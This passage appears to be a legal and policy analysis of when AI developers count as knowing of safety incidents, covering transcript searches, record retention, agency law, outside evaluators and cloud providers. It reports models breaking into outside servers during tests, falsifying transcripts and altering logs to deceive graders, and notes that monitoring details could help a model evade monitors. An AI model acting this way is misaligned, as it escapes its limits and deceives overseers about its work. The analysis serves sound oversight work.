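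A developer can search its records quickly with AI. Anthropic began its first search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, which would have taken one person about 11,750 hours at five minutes each. On this account, Anthropic didn't discover the incidents earlier because nobody had looked.

The later search of 481 million transcripts depended even more on automation. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. At five minutes each, one person would have needed more than 400 working years to check them, so Anthropic used Claude instead.

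The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues instead that reporting duties begin when a company knows something, and that finding out is expensive. It adds that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. The search probably cost a lot in total, but a developer with fewer transcripts would have less to search.

A fast search can also miss incidents. The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The search had covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents had occurred because Anthropic was wrong about which tests were offline. Network logs, where they exist, would probably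 be a safer starting point than a developer's beliefs about its own systems.

The wider search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of the search. A search that catches only 70% of incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic designed this search after studying those incidents.

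### Deleted, incomplete and protected records

A developer can search only the records it has kept. The 2026 searches show only how long, at minimum, developers kept some of their records. Anthropic still had the January transcript in August, and it could recheck exchanges on its feedback platforms that were at least eleven months old. OpenAI's chronology, published in August, begins with a file that an AI agent wrote in April. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the record of the Medicare breach before it started searching.

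LawAI recommends that California require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. That would protect evidence only after someone notices the incident. To protect transcripts of undiscovered incidents, the law would also need to set a minimum retention period for ordinary transcripts. Keeping test and training records for one year would have covered every break-in discussed here.

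Some records are incomplete from the start. Anthropic's system had not recorded flags on the feedback platforms, so the company had to go back to the raw exchanges. It said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. Models can also interfere with records. OpenAI found that some had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the software that graded them. It said none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but LawAI says some AI agents falsified their own transcripts. Both statements could be true if the agents altered one copy and the monitors read another. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a copy that their models cannot access.

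Privacy is a bigger obstacle to searching records of public use than records of tests. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so keeping every conversation for years would create a privacy risk. A developer could keep public conversations for less time, screen them with software, and let staff read only those flagged as serious. Staff looked at only 92 transcripts in Anthropic's search of its feedback platforms, which suggests that people may need to read very little.

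Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, mainly limits what a regulator can see. OpenAI used outside lawyers in its response to the Hugging Face attack and hired experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist them. American law generally protects the advice and communications in such an investigation but not the underlying facts, so a developer that learns of a break-in from its lawyers still knows about it. The developer should keep a separate factual record of its search, because otherwise the only description may be in a privileged memo.

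### What the developer should write down

A regulator could judge a search without repeating it if the developer recorded:

- which collections of records it searched, for which dates, and why it left out any others;
- what it was looking for, including the model, instructions and thresholds it used at each stage;
- how many known incidents each stage caught, and how many harmless transcripts it flagged;
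- when each serious flag appeared, who read it, and why they dismissed it or passed it on;
- which records it had deleted or never made.

The third item is the hardest to produce because real incidents are rare, but a developer could plant invented ones among its transcripts. If a monitor caught 90 of 100 planted incidents, its true catch rate for incidents of that kind would probably lie between about 83% and 94%. The planted incidents should include some in which the model's reasoning gives false reassurance, as Mythos 5's did.

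Randomly checking dismissed flags would also help, though a small sample is likely to catch only common mistakes. Anthropic's staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts that the company had attributed to outside red-teaming. That sample would almost certainly have included at least one case of real misuse if 10% of the 378 had contained it, but the chance would have been just over a quarter if only 1% had.

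METR's review of the Hugging Face attack is a useful model for describing a search's limits. It gives the main period covered, 7 to 13 July, the number of days its investigators spent at OpenAI, and a statement about what the company had redacted. A reader can see from this that the review would probably not have found an incident in May.

Publishing all these details could help a model or an attacker evade the monitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and give sensitive information to regulators or trusted outsiders. They want developers to disclose how they monitor models, whether they log interactions, and whether they have tested a model's ability to consistently fool the monitors. Outside testing can be valuable. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and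 found several new weaknesses.

A regulator would also need the power to check the developer's account. LawAI recommends that Cal OES be able to demand records and testimony and examine a developer's systems with outside experts. It also recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. If both recommendations were adopted, Cal OES could ask for the dismissed flags from a particular week and have outside experts read them.

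## When does an evaluator's or contractor's knowledge count as the developer's?

Outsiders who test or maintain a developer's models may notice an incident first. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator's engineer knew about the break-in on day 3, 17 days before anyone at the developer heard of it. The AI laws do not specify whether her knowledge counts as the developer's, so the general law of agency applies. A company is usually taken to know what its agents know, but an evaluator that designs and runs its own tests is probably not the developer's agent.

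### What the principal is taken to know

The American Law Institute publishes "restatements" that summarise American case law. These do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. The Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) makes agency depend on consent as well as control. The agent must agree to act for another person, called the principal, who must also agree.

The law generally treats a principal as knowing any fact the agent knows that is material to the agent's duties. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott 2003) gives the example of an art collector who hires an agent to buy land for a museum. The agent learns that somebody else has an unrecorded claim on the land, but keeps quiet because he will lose his commission if the sale falls through. The collector is still taken to know of the claim, and owns the land subject to it.

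She is taken to know even if the agent should have told her and didn't, or if she had let him know she preferred not to hear bad news. DeMott, who led the drafting of the third Restatement, thinks the rule is valuable partly because, without it, people could use agents to shield themselves from awkward facts, and outsiders would have to prove a private understanding that neither principal nor agent had reason to reveal. If a developer told a security contractor acting as its agent to send only a yearly summary, it would still be taken to know what the contractor saw in March.

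Attribution also covers what an agent has reason to know. In another of DeMott's examples, an estate agent sees small piles of sawdust around a building, recognises them as a sign of termites and does not look further. Her client is taken to have reason to know about the termites. If she never inspects the building, there is nothing to attribute, though the client may be liable for not carrying out an inspection that he owed the buyer and left to her. Similarly, a contractor's engineer has reason to suspect a break-in if he sees traffic to a stranger's server, but not if he never opens the logs. But a contractor that only has reason to know gives the developer only reason to know, which would not start the deadline under an AI law that requires actual knowledge.

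Courts disagree about whether it matters where the agent learned the fact. In an 1884 English case, a company secretary learned of a claim on the company's shares at a relative's funeral, and the court held that the company did not know of it. According to DeMott, most American courts ask only whether the fact was material to the agent's duties, although courts in Alabama and Minnesota have required more. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein 2013) states the rule more narrowly, as covering knowledge acquired in the course of the agency relationship. On the majority American view, the developer in the hypothetical case could be taken to know of the break-in on day 20 even though its engineer heard about it at a wedding, if incidents were part of her job.

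DeMott's main examples involve an agent who makes a deal with someone on the principal's behalf. An evaluator does not deal with Cal OES for the developer, so the need to protect people who relied on the agent is weaker. Still, courts have applied the rule in disputes with the government. In one tax case DeMott cites, someone had put untaxed diesel into a fuel company's truck, and the court attributed that person's knowledge to the company.

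### Disloyal agents and other people's secrets

The law does not attribute an agent's knowledge to the principal if the agent was working against the principal. Loewenstein describes this "adverse interest" exception as covering only conduct that is entirely adverse to the principal. It does not cover an agent who stays silent to protect his commission, because the principal's own arrangements gave him that motive. If the seller of the land had bribed the agent to keep quiet, the collector would not be taken to know of the claim.

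An evaluator might keep quiet about an incident because it fears losing the developer's next contract. This is like an agent keeping quiet to protect his commission, so if the evaluator is the developer's agent, the developer would be taken to know about the incident. The adverse-interest exception would more likely apply to a contractor's employee whom a rival paid to sabotage a test and hide the results.

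The other exception covers information that an agent has a duty to someone else to keep secret. A lawyer's knowledge is not attributed to one client if revealing it would breach a duty to another, and a North Carolina court applied the same reasoning to a company doctor who had treated employees. If an evaluator working for developers A and B finds a flaw in A's model and suspects that B's model shares it, B should not be taken to know what the evaluator had promised A to keep secret. The exception would not cover an incident involving B's own model, unless the evaluator had learned of it in confidence from someone else.

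### Control, authority and reporting back

An independent contractor is not usually an agent, because the customer buys a result and leaves the contractor to decide how to produce it. But agency depends on consent and control, so a firm whose contract calls it an "independent contractor" could still be the developer's agent if the developer directed its work.

Whether an evaluator is the developer's agent probably depends most on who decides what to test and how. A firm looks like an agent if it runs the developer's test suite on the developer's machines, follows the developer's instructions and stops when told to, but not if it chooses its own tests and draws its own conclusions. Restricting access is weaker evidence of control, because a developer may require an evaluator to work on site, use a company laptop and leave without copies, and still have no say over what it investigates.

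An evaluator or contractor is also more likely to be the developer's agent if it has authority to act for the developer. A security contractor that can shut down a test, replace passwords or contact a victim in the developer's name has that authority, while an evaluator that only writes a report has much less.

A duty to report back does not by itself show that a contractor is the developer's agent. Agents ordinarily have to tell their principals about material facts, but people who are not agents often promise to do so too. American health-data law, for example, requires contractors to notify their customers of data breaches whether or not they are agents.

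### Health data: two starting dates

The American rules apply to "covered entities", such as hospitals and health insurers, and to "business associates", the outside firms that handle patient data for them. Under 45 CFR 164.404, reprinted in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), a hospital discovers a breach on the first day it knows of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. The hospital is taken to know whatever a member of its workforce or an agent knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence, unless that person committed the breach.

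A separate rule, eCFR's *Notification by a business associate* (2009), requires the outside firm to notify the hospital of a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most. The hospital has up to 60 days to notify patients. The health department explained in the Federal Register (2009) that the hospital's period starts when the firm discovers the breach if the firm is the hospital's agent, or when the firm notifies the hospital if it is an independent contractor.

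Suppose the rule for hospitals applied to AI developers, and an evaluator discovered a break-in on day 3. If the evaluator was the developer's agent, the developer's report would be due by day 63. If it was an independent contractor, it could notify the developer as late as day 63, and the report could be due as late as day 123. These are outer limits, since both must act without unreasonable delay. Still, the possibility of a later deadline gives hospitals a reason to avoid controlling their contractors too closely, and an AI law that copied the distinction could give developers the same reason.

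The health department says contractors should not wait to give notice until they know more. In its example, a storage company finds several boxes of medical records missing but cannot tell whose they are. The company should notify the hospital, which may be better able to identify the patients. An evaluator that sees the model it is testing enter an unknown server should likewise notify the developer, since the developer may have logs that identify the server's owner.

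The department declined to specify who at the hospital should receive the notice, reasoning that the two organisations already had channels for communicating. OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia progressed slowly, which suggests that naming a recipient is worthwhile where no such channels exist. The rules do require the contract itself to oblige the associate to report any breach it becomes aware of, according to Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

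### Data protection: a rule that regulators reversed

Under European data-protection law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a firm that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller must report a serious enough breach to a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. The processor must notify the controller "without undue delay", but the law sets no fixed number of hours.

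In October 2017, a group of EU regulators called the Article 29 Working Party published draft guidelines under which the controller would become aware of a breach as soon as its processor did. The law firm WilmerHale called this view "somewhat surprising" in *The Article 29 Working Party Releases Draft Guidelines on Breach Notification*. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank funded by a law firm and 56 companies, sent recommendations on subjects including the division of responsibilities between controllers and processors.

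The final guidelines treat the controller as aware once the processor has informed it. OneTrust, which sells compliance software, attributes the change to opposition from controllers and processors. It says the draft would have left controllers little or no time to prepare a report, even with a diligent processor, and would have made contract negotiations more contentious. For example, if a processor took two days to confirm a breach and tell the controller, the controller would have had one day left.

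The regulators changed their conclusion between the draft and the final version but gave the same reason for both: the controller uses the processor to achieve its purposes, and "therefore" becomes aware at the stated moment. That reason supports the draft better, since a controller uses its processor whether or not the processor has reported anything. The final version is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a company cannot report a breach it has not been told about. It also simplifies the processor's task, as the processor has to establish only that a breach occurred and the controller assesses the risk. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018 (EDPB 2022, version history).

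The Irish regulator soon limited the protection that the final version gave controllers. In 2020, according to the law firm Goodwin Procter, the regulator fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000. A bug in Twitter's Android app had exposed some users' private posts. The American parent company, acting as processor, learned of the problem but did not promptly tell the Irish company's data protection officer. The Irish company argued that its 72 hours could not start before it actually knew.

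The regulator replied that, under this argument, a controller would never have to report a breach if its processor stayed silent. It accepted that a controller normally becomes aware of a breach when the processor reports it. But it said a controller must have an effective process for hearing from its processors, and that a controller whose process is missing or fails has "constructive awareness" of the breach. The two companies belonged to the same group, so the Irish company was better placed than most customers to insist on prompt notice. Goodwin Procter nevertheless reads the decision as applying to controllers and processors generally.

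### Medicines: contracted staff

The simplest rule is in the European Medicines Agency's guidance on drug safety, under which the reporting period starts when any of a company's personnel, including contractors, receive a report of a suspected side effect with the minimum required details. The company gets no extra time if a contracted call centre is slow to forward the report, and nobody has to decide whether the call centre was legally the company's agent.

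Treating a contractor's knowledge as the developer's makes sense when the contractor was hired to receive incident reports. A developer that paid an outside firm to run its incident inbox could hardly object if the reporting deadline started when a message reached the firm. The same treatment is harder to justify when an evaluator hired to measure a model's skill at chemistry comes across an incident by accident.

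The table shows how each approach applies to the hypothetical case if the evaluator formally notified the developer on day 20. It does not account for the flag in the developer's own records.

| Approach | Day on which the developer would know |
|---|---|
| Health data, if the evaluator is an agent | Day 3, or earlier if diligence would have revealed the break-in |
| Health data, if the evaluator is an independent contractor | Day 20 |
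| Data protection, 2017 draft | Day 3 |
| Data protection, final guidelines | Day 20 |
| Data protection, Irish decision on Twitter | The day a working process would have brought the news, perhaps day 4 |
| Medicines | Day 3, if the evaluator counts as contracted staff |

### Security and data-labelling contractors

A security contractor that watches a developer's logs and responds to alerts is the outsider most likely to be the developer's agent, because it works under the developer's direction, can act on the developer's behalf, and deals with incidents as part of its job. If its analyst reads an alert and recognises a break-in, the developer would probably be taken to know about it.

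What data labelers and answer raters know is less likely to count as the developer's knowledge. The developer may control their work closely with detailed instructions, but their duties are to judge answers, not to look for incidents. A rater who notices that a model claims to have entered a real company's server may know something that is not material to those duties. The developer can change this by telling raters to flag such claims.

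Contractors can also cause an incident themselves, like those who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Under the health-data rule, a wrongdoer's own knowledge would not count as the developer's, but the knowledge of a supervisor who found out would, if the supervisor was the developer's agent.

### Paid evaluators and unpaid researchers

Some paid test firms are the developer's agents and others are not. The breaches that involved Irregular show that the terms on which a firm runs a test can matter as much as who employs the person watching it. If the developer designed the test and the firm only operated it, a court could well find agency. Whether the firm is paid does not settle the question, since the Restatement allows for unpaid agents.

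The EU Code's standards for outside evaluators favour independence, because they set out what the developer should provide but give it no power to direct what the evaluators do with it. According to METR's summary of the AI laws, signatories are expected to bring in outside testers for each new frontier model they release, and at least twice a year for their most capable models. New models that are similarly safe or safer than an existing one are exempt. Evaluators should have adequate time, with at least 20 business days recommended, and adequate access, which may include a model's chains of thought and a version with few safeguards.

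METR's own investigation at OpenAI was similar. OpenAI had the right to redact the published review, but the investigators drew their own conclusions. They were probably not OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI would have learned what they found only when they shared it.

An unpaid researcher who finds a problem without any agreement with the developer cannot be its agent, because neither side has consented. Companies that pay rewards for reported faults set rules for researchers. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership notes that responsible programmes forbid them to try to access other people's data. Such rules limit what researchers may do, but the company does not choose their targets or methods. The developer learns of the fault when someone there reads the researcher's message.

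### Government institutes and embedded evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. They may need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but they do not act on its behalf or take its orders, so attributing their knowledge to the developer would be very hard to justify. They may also hold classified information that they cannot share. Telling one of them about an incident would not satisfy the AI laws either, since neither is the authority that California or the EU has named to receive reports.

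Embedded evaluators are a harder case. ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI had pledged to match this. Like employees, these evaluators might attend internal meetings, read staff messages and see incidents as they unfold. But under the Restatement, someone is an employee only if the employer has the power to decide how they do their work. By that definition, an evaluator who works inside the developer is not an employee if another organisation decides what she examines.

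This could change if the developer began to rely on the embedded evaluator. Suppose its staff stopped reviewing some alerts because she was reading them. She would then be doing part of the developer's monitoring, and if she did it under the developer's direction, her knowledge of those alerts should probably count as the developer's. The embedding agreement could avoid this by stating who directs her work and leaving the developer responsible for its own alerts.

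### The Illinois auditors

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. METR explains that the audit checks whether the developer has followed the processes the Act requires, not whether its models are safe. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the statute and professional auditing standards determine much of the work, so the auditor is unlikely to be the developer's agent.

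An auditor could still come across an unreported incident. For example, while checking whether staff followed the procedure for reading alerts, the auditor might open a sample of alerts and find one that describes a break-in. The developer has to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can insist on confidentiality agreements, restrict copying and require the review to take place on its premises.

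The audit report must cover compliance, internal controls and any material departures from the rules. If the auditor mentioned the break-in only there, the developer might not hear of it for months. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, so its staff will have to read it and could hardly deny knowing what it contains. But the state's 72-hour deadline is meant to produce a warning much sooner. The audit contract should therefore require the auditor to tell the developer about a suspected incident at once, separately from the report.

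American courts have more often considered attribution in the other direction. When a company sues its auditor for missing a fraud, the auditor may argue that the company already knew because its own officers committed it. DeMott notes that this defence does not protect an auditor who colluded with those officers. If a developer's managers hid an incident from the Illinois auditor and the developer later blamed the auditor for missing it, the auditor might make the same argument.

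### The objection to attribution

If the general law treated an evaluator as the developer's agent, the evaluator would also owe the developer an agent's duties. The Restatement requires agents to act loyally for the principal's benefit, obey its lawful instructions and keep its confidential information from being used for anyone else's purposes. An evaluator that owed these duties to the developer would not look independent to the public or a regulator.

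A legislature could avoid that problem by counting the evaluator's knowledge as the developer's without calling the evaluator an agent, as the medicines guidance does for contractors. But DeMott's justification for attribution would then not apply. She accepts that the rule can be unfair to a principal that took every reasonable precaution, but defends it because principals choose their agents and influence how those agents behave through instructions and rewards. The less control a developer has over an evaluator, the weaker the reason to penalise the developer for what the evaluator failed to report.

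Attribution could also discourage testing, since with every outside test the developer would risk missing a deadline it did not know had started. The effect depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose that one outside test in 20 reveals a reportable incident, and that in half of those cases the evaluator tells the developer too late to meet the deadline. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost is 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $25,000 a test. That is a small deterrent if a serious evaluation costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the developer could reduce it by insisting on prompt notice.

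Attributing an evaluator's knowledge to the developer may matter more for the kind of testing developers commission than for the amount. Signatories of the EU Code cannot simply stop commissioning outside tests, but attribution would give them one more reason to favour evaluators who ask narrow questions and see few records. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the rules in other fields had this effect, so the objection to attribution rests on theory and on the reaction to the 2017 data-protection draft.

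### A duty to notify the developer

Requiring evaluators to notify the developer within a fixed time would speed up reporting nearly as much as attributing their knowledge to the developer. If evaluators and contractors had 24 hours to give notice after learning facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident, and New York's 72 hours ran from that notice, the evaluator in the hypothetical case would notify the developer by day 4 and the report would be due on day 7. It would be due on day 6 under attribution and on day 23 without either rule. The notification duty would bring the deadline forward by 16 days, compared with 17 under attribution, without anyone having to decide whether the evaluator was an agent.

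The health-data limit of 60 days would be far too long here, and the parties could dispute what "without undue delay" means. The evaluator should not have to classify the event. It could give the model, the time and what happened in a first notice, and the developer could then decide whether the law requires a report.

Developers could put the duty in their contracts now. But a developer that would rather not have known about a finding has little reason to sue an evaluator for reporting it late, so the duty may go unenforced. A legislature could fix this by requiring the clause and letting the state penalise firms that break it. It should also prevent the parties from waiving the duty, since a developer could otherwise ask to receive nothing before the final report.

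The developer needs a corresponding duty to maintain a working reporting channel, with a named recipient and weekend cover. The Irish decision on Twitter suggests a suitable penalty for neglecting this duty, which is to treat the developer as knowing about an incident from the day a working channel would have delivered the news. Like the British insurance rule on information available from others, this would make the developer responsible for information it could have arranged to receive, but not for an incident that an evaluator deliberately concealed.

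A duty to report what they find would suit paid evaluators, contractors and auditors. It would work badly for unpaid researchers, because some would stop looking if a discovery exposed them to a penalty, and California could not easily impose it on a foreign government's institute. For both of these groups, a well-publicised channel for voluntary reports is probably enough.

### Should evaluators report to the authorities?

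Notifying the developer does not help if the developer then spends a month deliberating, as OpenAI did after finding the Medicare breach. Evaluators could avoid that delay by reporting directly to Cal OES or the AI Office. California, New York and Illinois already allow anyone to report an incident but do not require evaluators to.

Confidentiality may stop an evaluator from reporting a danger to the responsible authority. METR describes protections in California and Illinois for a developer's employees who report dangers, including a ban on contracts that suppress such disclosures. These protections may not cover an engineer who works for an outside evaluator, and her firm may have promised the developer to keep everything it learns secret. If legislators want evaluators to come forward, they should make such promises unenforceable when an evaluator reports to the authority.

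Compulsory direct reporting has drawbacks too. An evaluator often sees only part of the evidence, and may mistake a simulated server for a real one. A developer could decline to rehire an evaluator that reported an incident, so evaluators who depend on a few customers would have a reason to interpret their duty narrowly. An evaluator whose misconfigured test let the model escape its test environment would also have to report its own mistake.

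One compromise would require the evaluator to send the developer the full facts and, at the same time, send the authority a one-line notice naming the developer and the date it was told of a suspected incident. The notice would reveal almost nothing confidential and would not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It would give the authority evidence of when the developer knew that didn't depend on the developer's own account, which was the main source in the 2026 cases. If no report or explanation followed within the deadline, the authority could ask for one. When lives are in immediate danger, the evaluator should also give the authority the full facts, without waiting for the developer.

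## When does information held by cloud providers and business customers count?

An evaluator's staff usually understand what they see during a test, but a cloud provider may hold the transcript of a break-in for weeks without its staff knowing what it contains. Similarly, a bank that uses a model may notice odd behaviour without recognising it as a safety incident. What a developer can learn from these companies depends mainly on who operates the model. The developer may run it and use the cloud provider only to store data, the cloud provider may run it for its own customers, or a customer may run it.

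### When the provider only supplies storage and machines

In the hypothetical case, the developer owns the transcript on the cloud provider's server and can open it at any time. For the purposes of a reasonable search, the transcript is the same as a file on the developer's own machines.

The cloud provider also has its own records, such as logs of what its staff and systems did and complaints about IP addresses on its network. The developer normally sees these only if the provider shares them. The complaints could be very important, because someone who looks up an intruder's IP address may find the cloud provider's name and write to the provider instead of the developer.

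A developer may still operate a model that customers buy through a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the Claude models that Microsoft sells, even those that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also describes Anthropic as the operator. Anthropic's safety systems flag content for the company to review. When a model runs on Azure, Anthropic stores the flagged content there and the safety scores on its own systems. Anthropic could not plausibly claim that it lacked access to flagged content because the content was stored on Microsoft's hardware.

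### When the provider runs the model

Developers have traditionally seen very little of what happens when a cloud provider runs their models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies each model on its Bedrock service into accounts that the developer cannot enter. In April 2026, AWS said that developers therefore had no access to Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the models' answers. Microsoft makes a similar promise about the OpenAI models it runs on Azure. Microsoft's systems check for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review, but any human reviewers are Microsoft employees.

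Anthropic changed this arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model on Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could let its staff read them. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* confirms the sharing and the 30-day limit.

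Within months, AWS reversed the policy that had let Anthropic read records of the model's use. Under the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the records for up to 30 days and its own staff may review them, but Anthropic receives nothing.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still requires Fable prompts to be kept for at least 30 days by default on every platform, including Bedrock. Read with AWS's terms, this rule determines how long the records are kept but doesn't determine whether Anthropic can see them.

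Google Cloud shares more with developers. It logs every prompt and answer for the outside models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's flagship models, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Both Google and the developers run automated tools on the logs. Customers of Fable 5 must also agree to share their data with Anthropic. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the logs for OpenAI's models are kept in storage Google owns, and a customer can avoid the logging only if OpenAI approves.

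| Service | Who runs the model | Who keeps prompts and answers | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Content its safety systems flag |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, for samples chosen for human review | No prompts or answers |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for up to 30 days | No prompts or answers |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google | Google, for up to 30 days | Data that customers must agree to share |
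| OpenAI flagship models on Google Cloud | Google | Google, for up to 30 days | Results of automated tools; staff access is unclear |
| A model the customer downloads | The customer | The customer, if it keeps logs | Only what the customer reports |

### Services that keep no customer data

When customers buy access directly from OpenAI, the company keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can choose "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store their prompts or the answers. Without these records, some misuse is almost impossible to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern.

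OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed monitoring that leaves the records with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which software reads stored conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected risk. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. One bank that helped design it said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

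The two designs could give the developers different knowledge of the same event. OpenAI would have a flag but could not read the conversation to check it, so if a rule required someone to check each flag, OpenAI would have to ask the customer. Anthropic might know nothing until the customer contacted it. Its announcement does not mention any obligation for customers to pass on what they find, or make clear whether Anthropic keeps a copy of each flag.

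After giving written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer and have staff read flagged content if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. But it cannot recover earlier conversations that nobody kept, so after a severe alert on Monday, it might be able to read the next week's conversations but not Monday's.

### When a customer runs or modifies the model

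A developer knows least about a model that a customer runs for itself. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, a customer can put the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on virtual machines it manages in Azure, or download the model and run it anywhere. A customer that downloads the model is responsible for its own data handling.

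A customer can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. When customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft tests the result for harmful answers but logs only whether the customer may deploy it. If a model that passed this test later broke into a stranger's server, OpenAI would have no test results showing how the fine-tuned version differed from its own.

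The developer may still know which customers to ask. For some models that Microsoft runs itself, Microsoft may give the developer customers' contact details and usage volume, but not their prompts. The developer of a freely downloadable model may not have even the contact details or usage volume.

### "Possession, custody, or control"

American courts have a test for when a company must obtain information that someone else holds. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party to a lawsuit must produce requested documents that are in its "possession, custody, or control". Rule 45 applies the same test to people outside the lawsuit who receive a subpoena. A company can control a file that nobody has read, so meeting this test doesn't establish that the company knows what the file contains. But a disclosure law could use the phrase to define which records a reasonable search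 must cover.

Courts disagree about what "control" means. According to the Sedona Conference (2024), an American legal research institute, some courts ask whether the party has a legal right to the documents, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to get them. The institute recommends the first test, under which a party must have either the documents or "the legal right to obtain and produce" them on demand.

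New York's federal courts use the practical-ability test. In *Signify v. TP-Link* (2022), as summarised by the law firm Sidley, the judge said that a party's control may extend to documents held by a parent or sister company if the party has the practical ability to obtain them. The federal appeals court that covers California required a legal right to obtain the documents in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). A developer in San Francisco and one in New York could therefore have to produce different records under the same wording.

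It is also unclear which courts use which test. ABA Litigation News (2020) lists the Fourth and Tenth Circuits under both the practical ability test and a third test, "legal right plus", which requires a party that has no right to the documents to identify who holds them. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge, has questioned whether either main test suits work data on employees' own phones, and has called for amendments to the rules.

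| Information | Legal right | Practical ability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own transcripts in rented storage | Covered | Covered |
| The storage provider's internal security logs | Covered only if the contract gives access | Covered if the provider normally supplies them when asked |
| Prompts that a provider keeps and has promised not to share | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Prompts that customers have agreed to share with the developer | Covered | Covered |
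| Logs of a customer that runs the model itself | Covered only if the licence allows inspection | Covered if the customer routinely hands them over |

The legal-right test is easier to apply, since a court can read the contract. But it has the same weakness as the narrower meaning of "available" in British insurance law, because a developer can sign away its access. Anthropic gave up its access to Fable prompts on Bedrock after customers objected on privacy grounds, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid learning of incidents. The test would still treat it the same as a developer that gave up access to stay ignorant of them.

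A regulator would probably fail if it argued that, under the practical-ability test, Anthropic could still get the prompts because it had once made sharing a condition of using the model. The courts' examples involve related companies and documents that a party can get in the normal course of business, not documents it might get by negotiating new terms. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Possession, Custody, or Control* (2015) also warned that the test could compel service providers to produce clients' information that the providers had no right to demand. Eversheds Sutherland's *New Sedona Conference Commentary Recommends Restricting the Reach of Document Requests* reports that the final version of the commentary rejected the test.

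"Legal right plus" may be the most useful version for AI incidents. Under it, if the AI Office asked Anthropic about an attack carried out through Bedrock, Anthropic would have to reply that AWS held the records. The AI Office could then ask AWS for them before the 30 days ran out.

### An example: copied weights

Suppose a cloud provider stores a developer's weights. On day 0, the provider's security team sees signs that someone has copied them. It investigates for ten days before telling the developer. If the developer has signed the EU Code, its five-day deadline applies. (California's law would not require a report unless the theft led to death or injury.)

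| What counts as the developer's knowledge | Day of knowledge | Report due under the EU deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Day 10 | Day 15 |
| Reasonable search, if the developer's own access logs show the copying and it should check them daily | Day 1 | Day 6 |
| Reasonable search, if only the provider has evidence and would reveal it at a security call on day 7 | Day 7 | Day 12 |
| Reasonable search, if only the provider has evidence and the developer has no reason to ask | Day 10 | Day 15 |
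| Full attribution of the provider's knowledge | Day 0 | Day 5 |

Whether a reasonable search would uncover the theft depends largely on how the thief got in. If he used a stolen password for the developer's account, the developer's own logs would probably show a large download. If he came in through the provider's internal systems, those logs might show nothing, and the developer would have to ask the provider. A right to see the provider's alerts would help only if the developer had a reason to use it, or if the two companies spoke regularly.

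Full attribution would make the report due five days before the developer heard anything. The law of agency is unlikely to produce that result, because the provider runs its own security team and does not take orders from the developer. Even with full attribution, the Code's deadline might not start, because the provider's staff may see only that a very large file has left a customer's account, without knowing that it contains a model.

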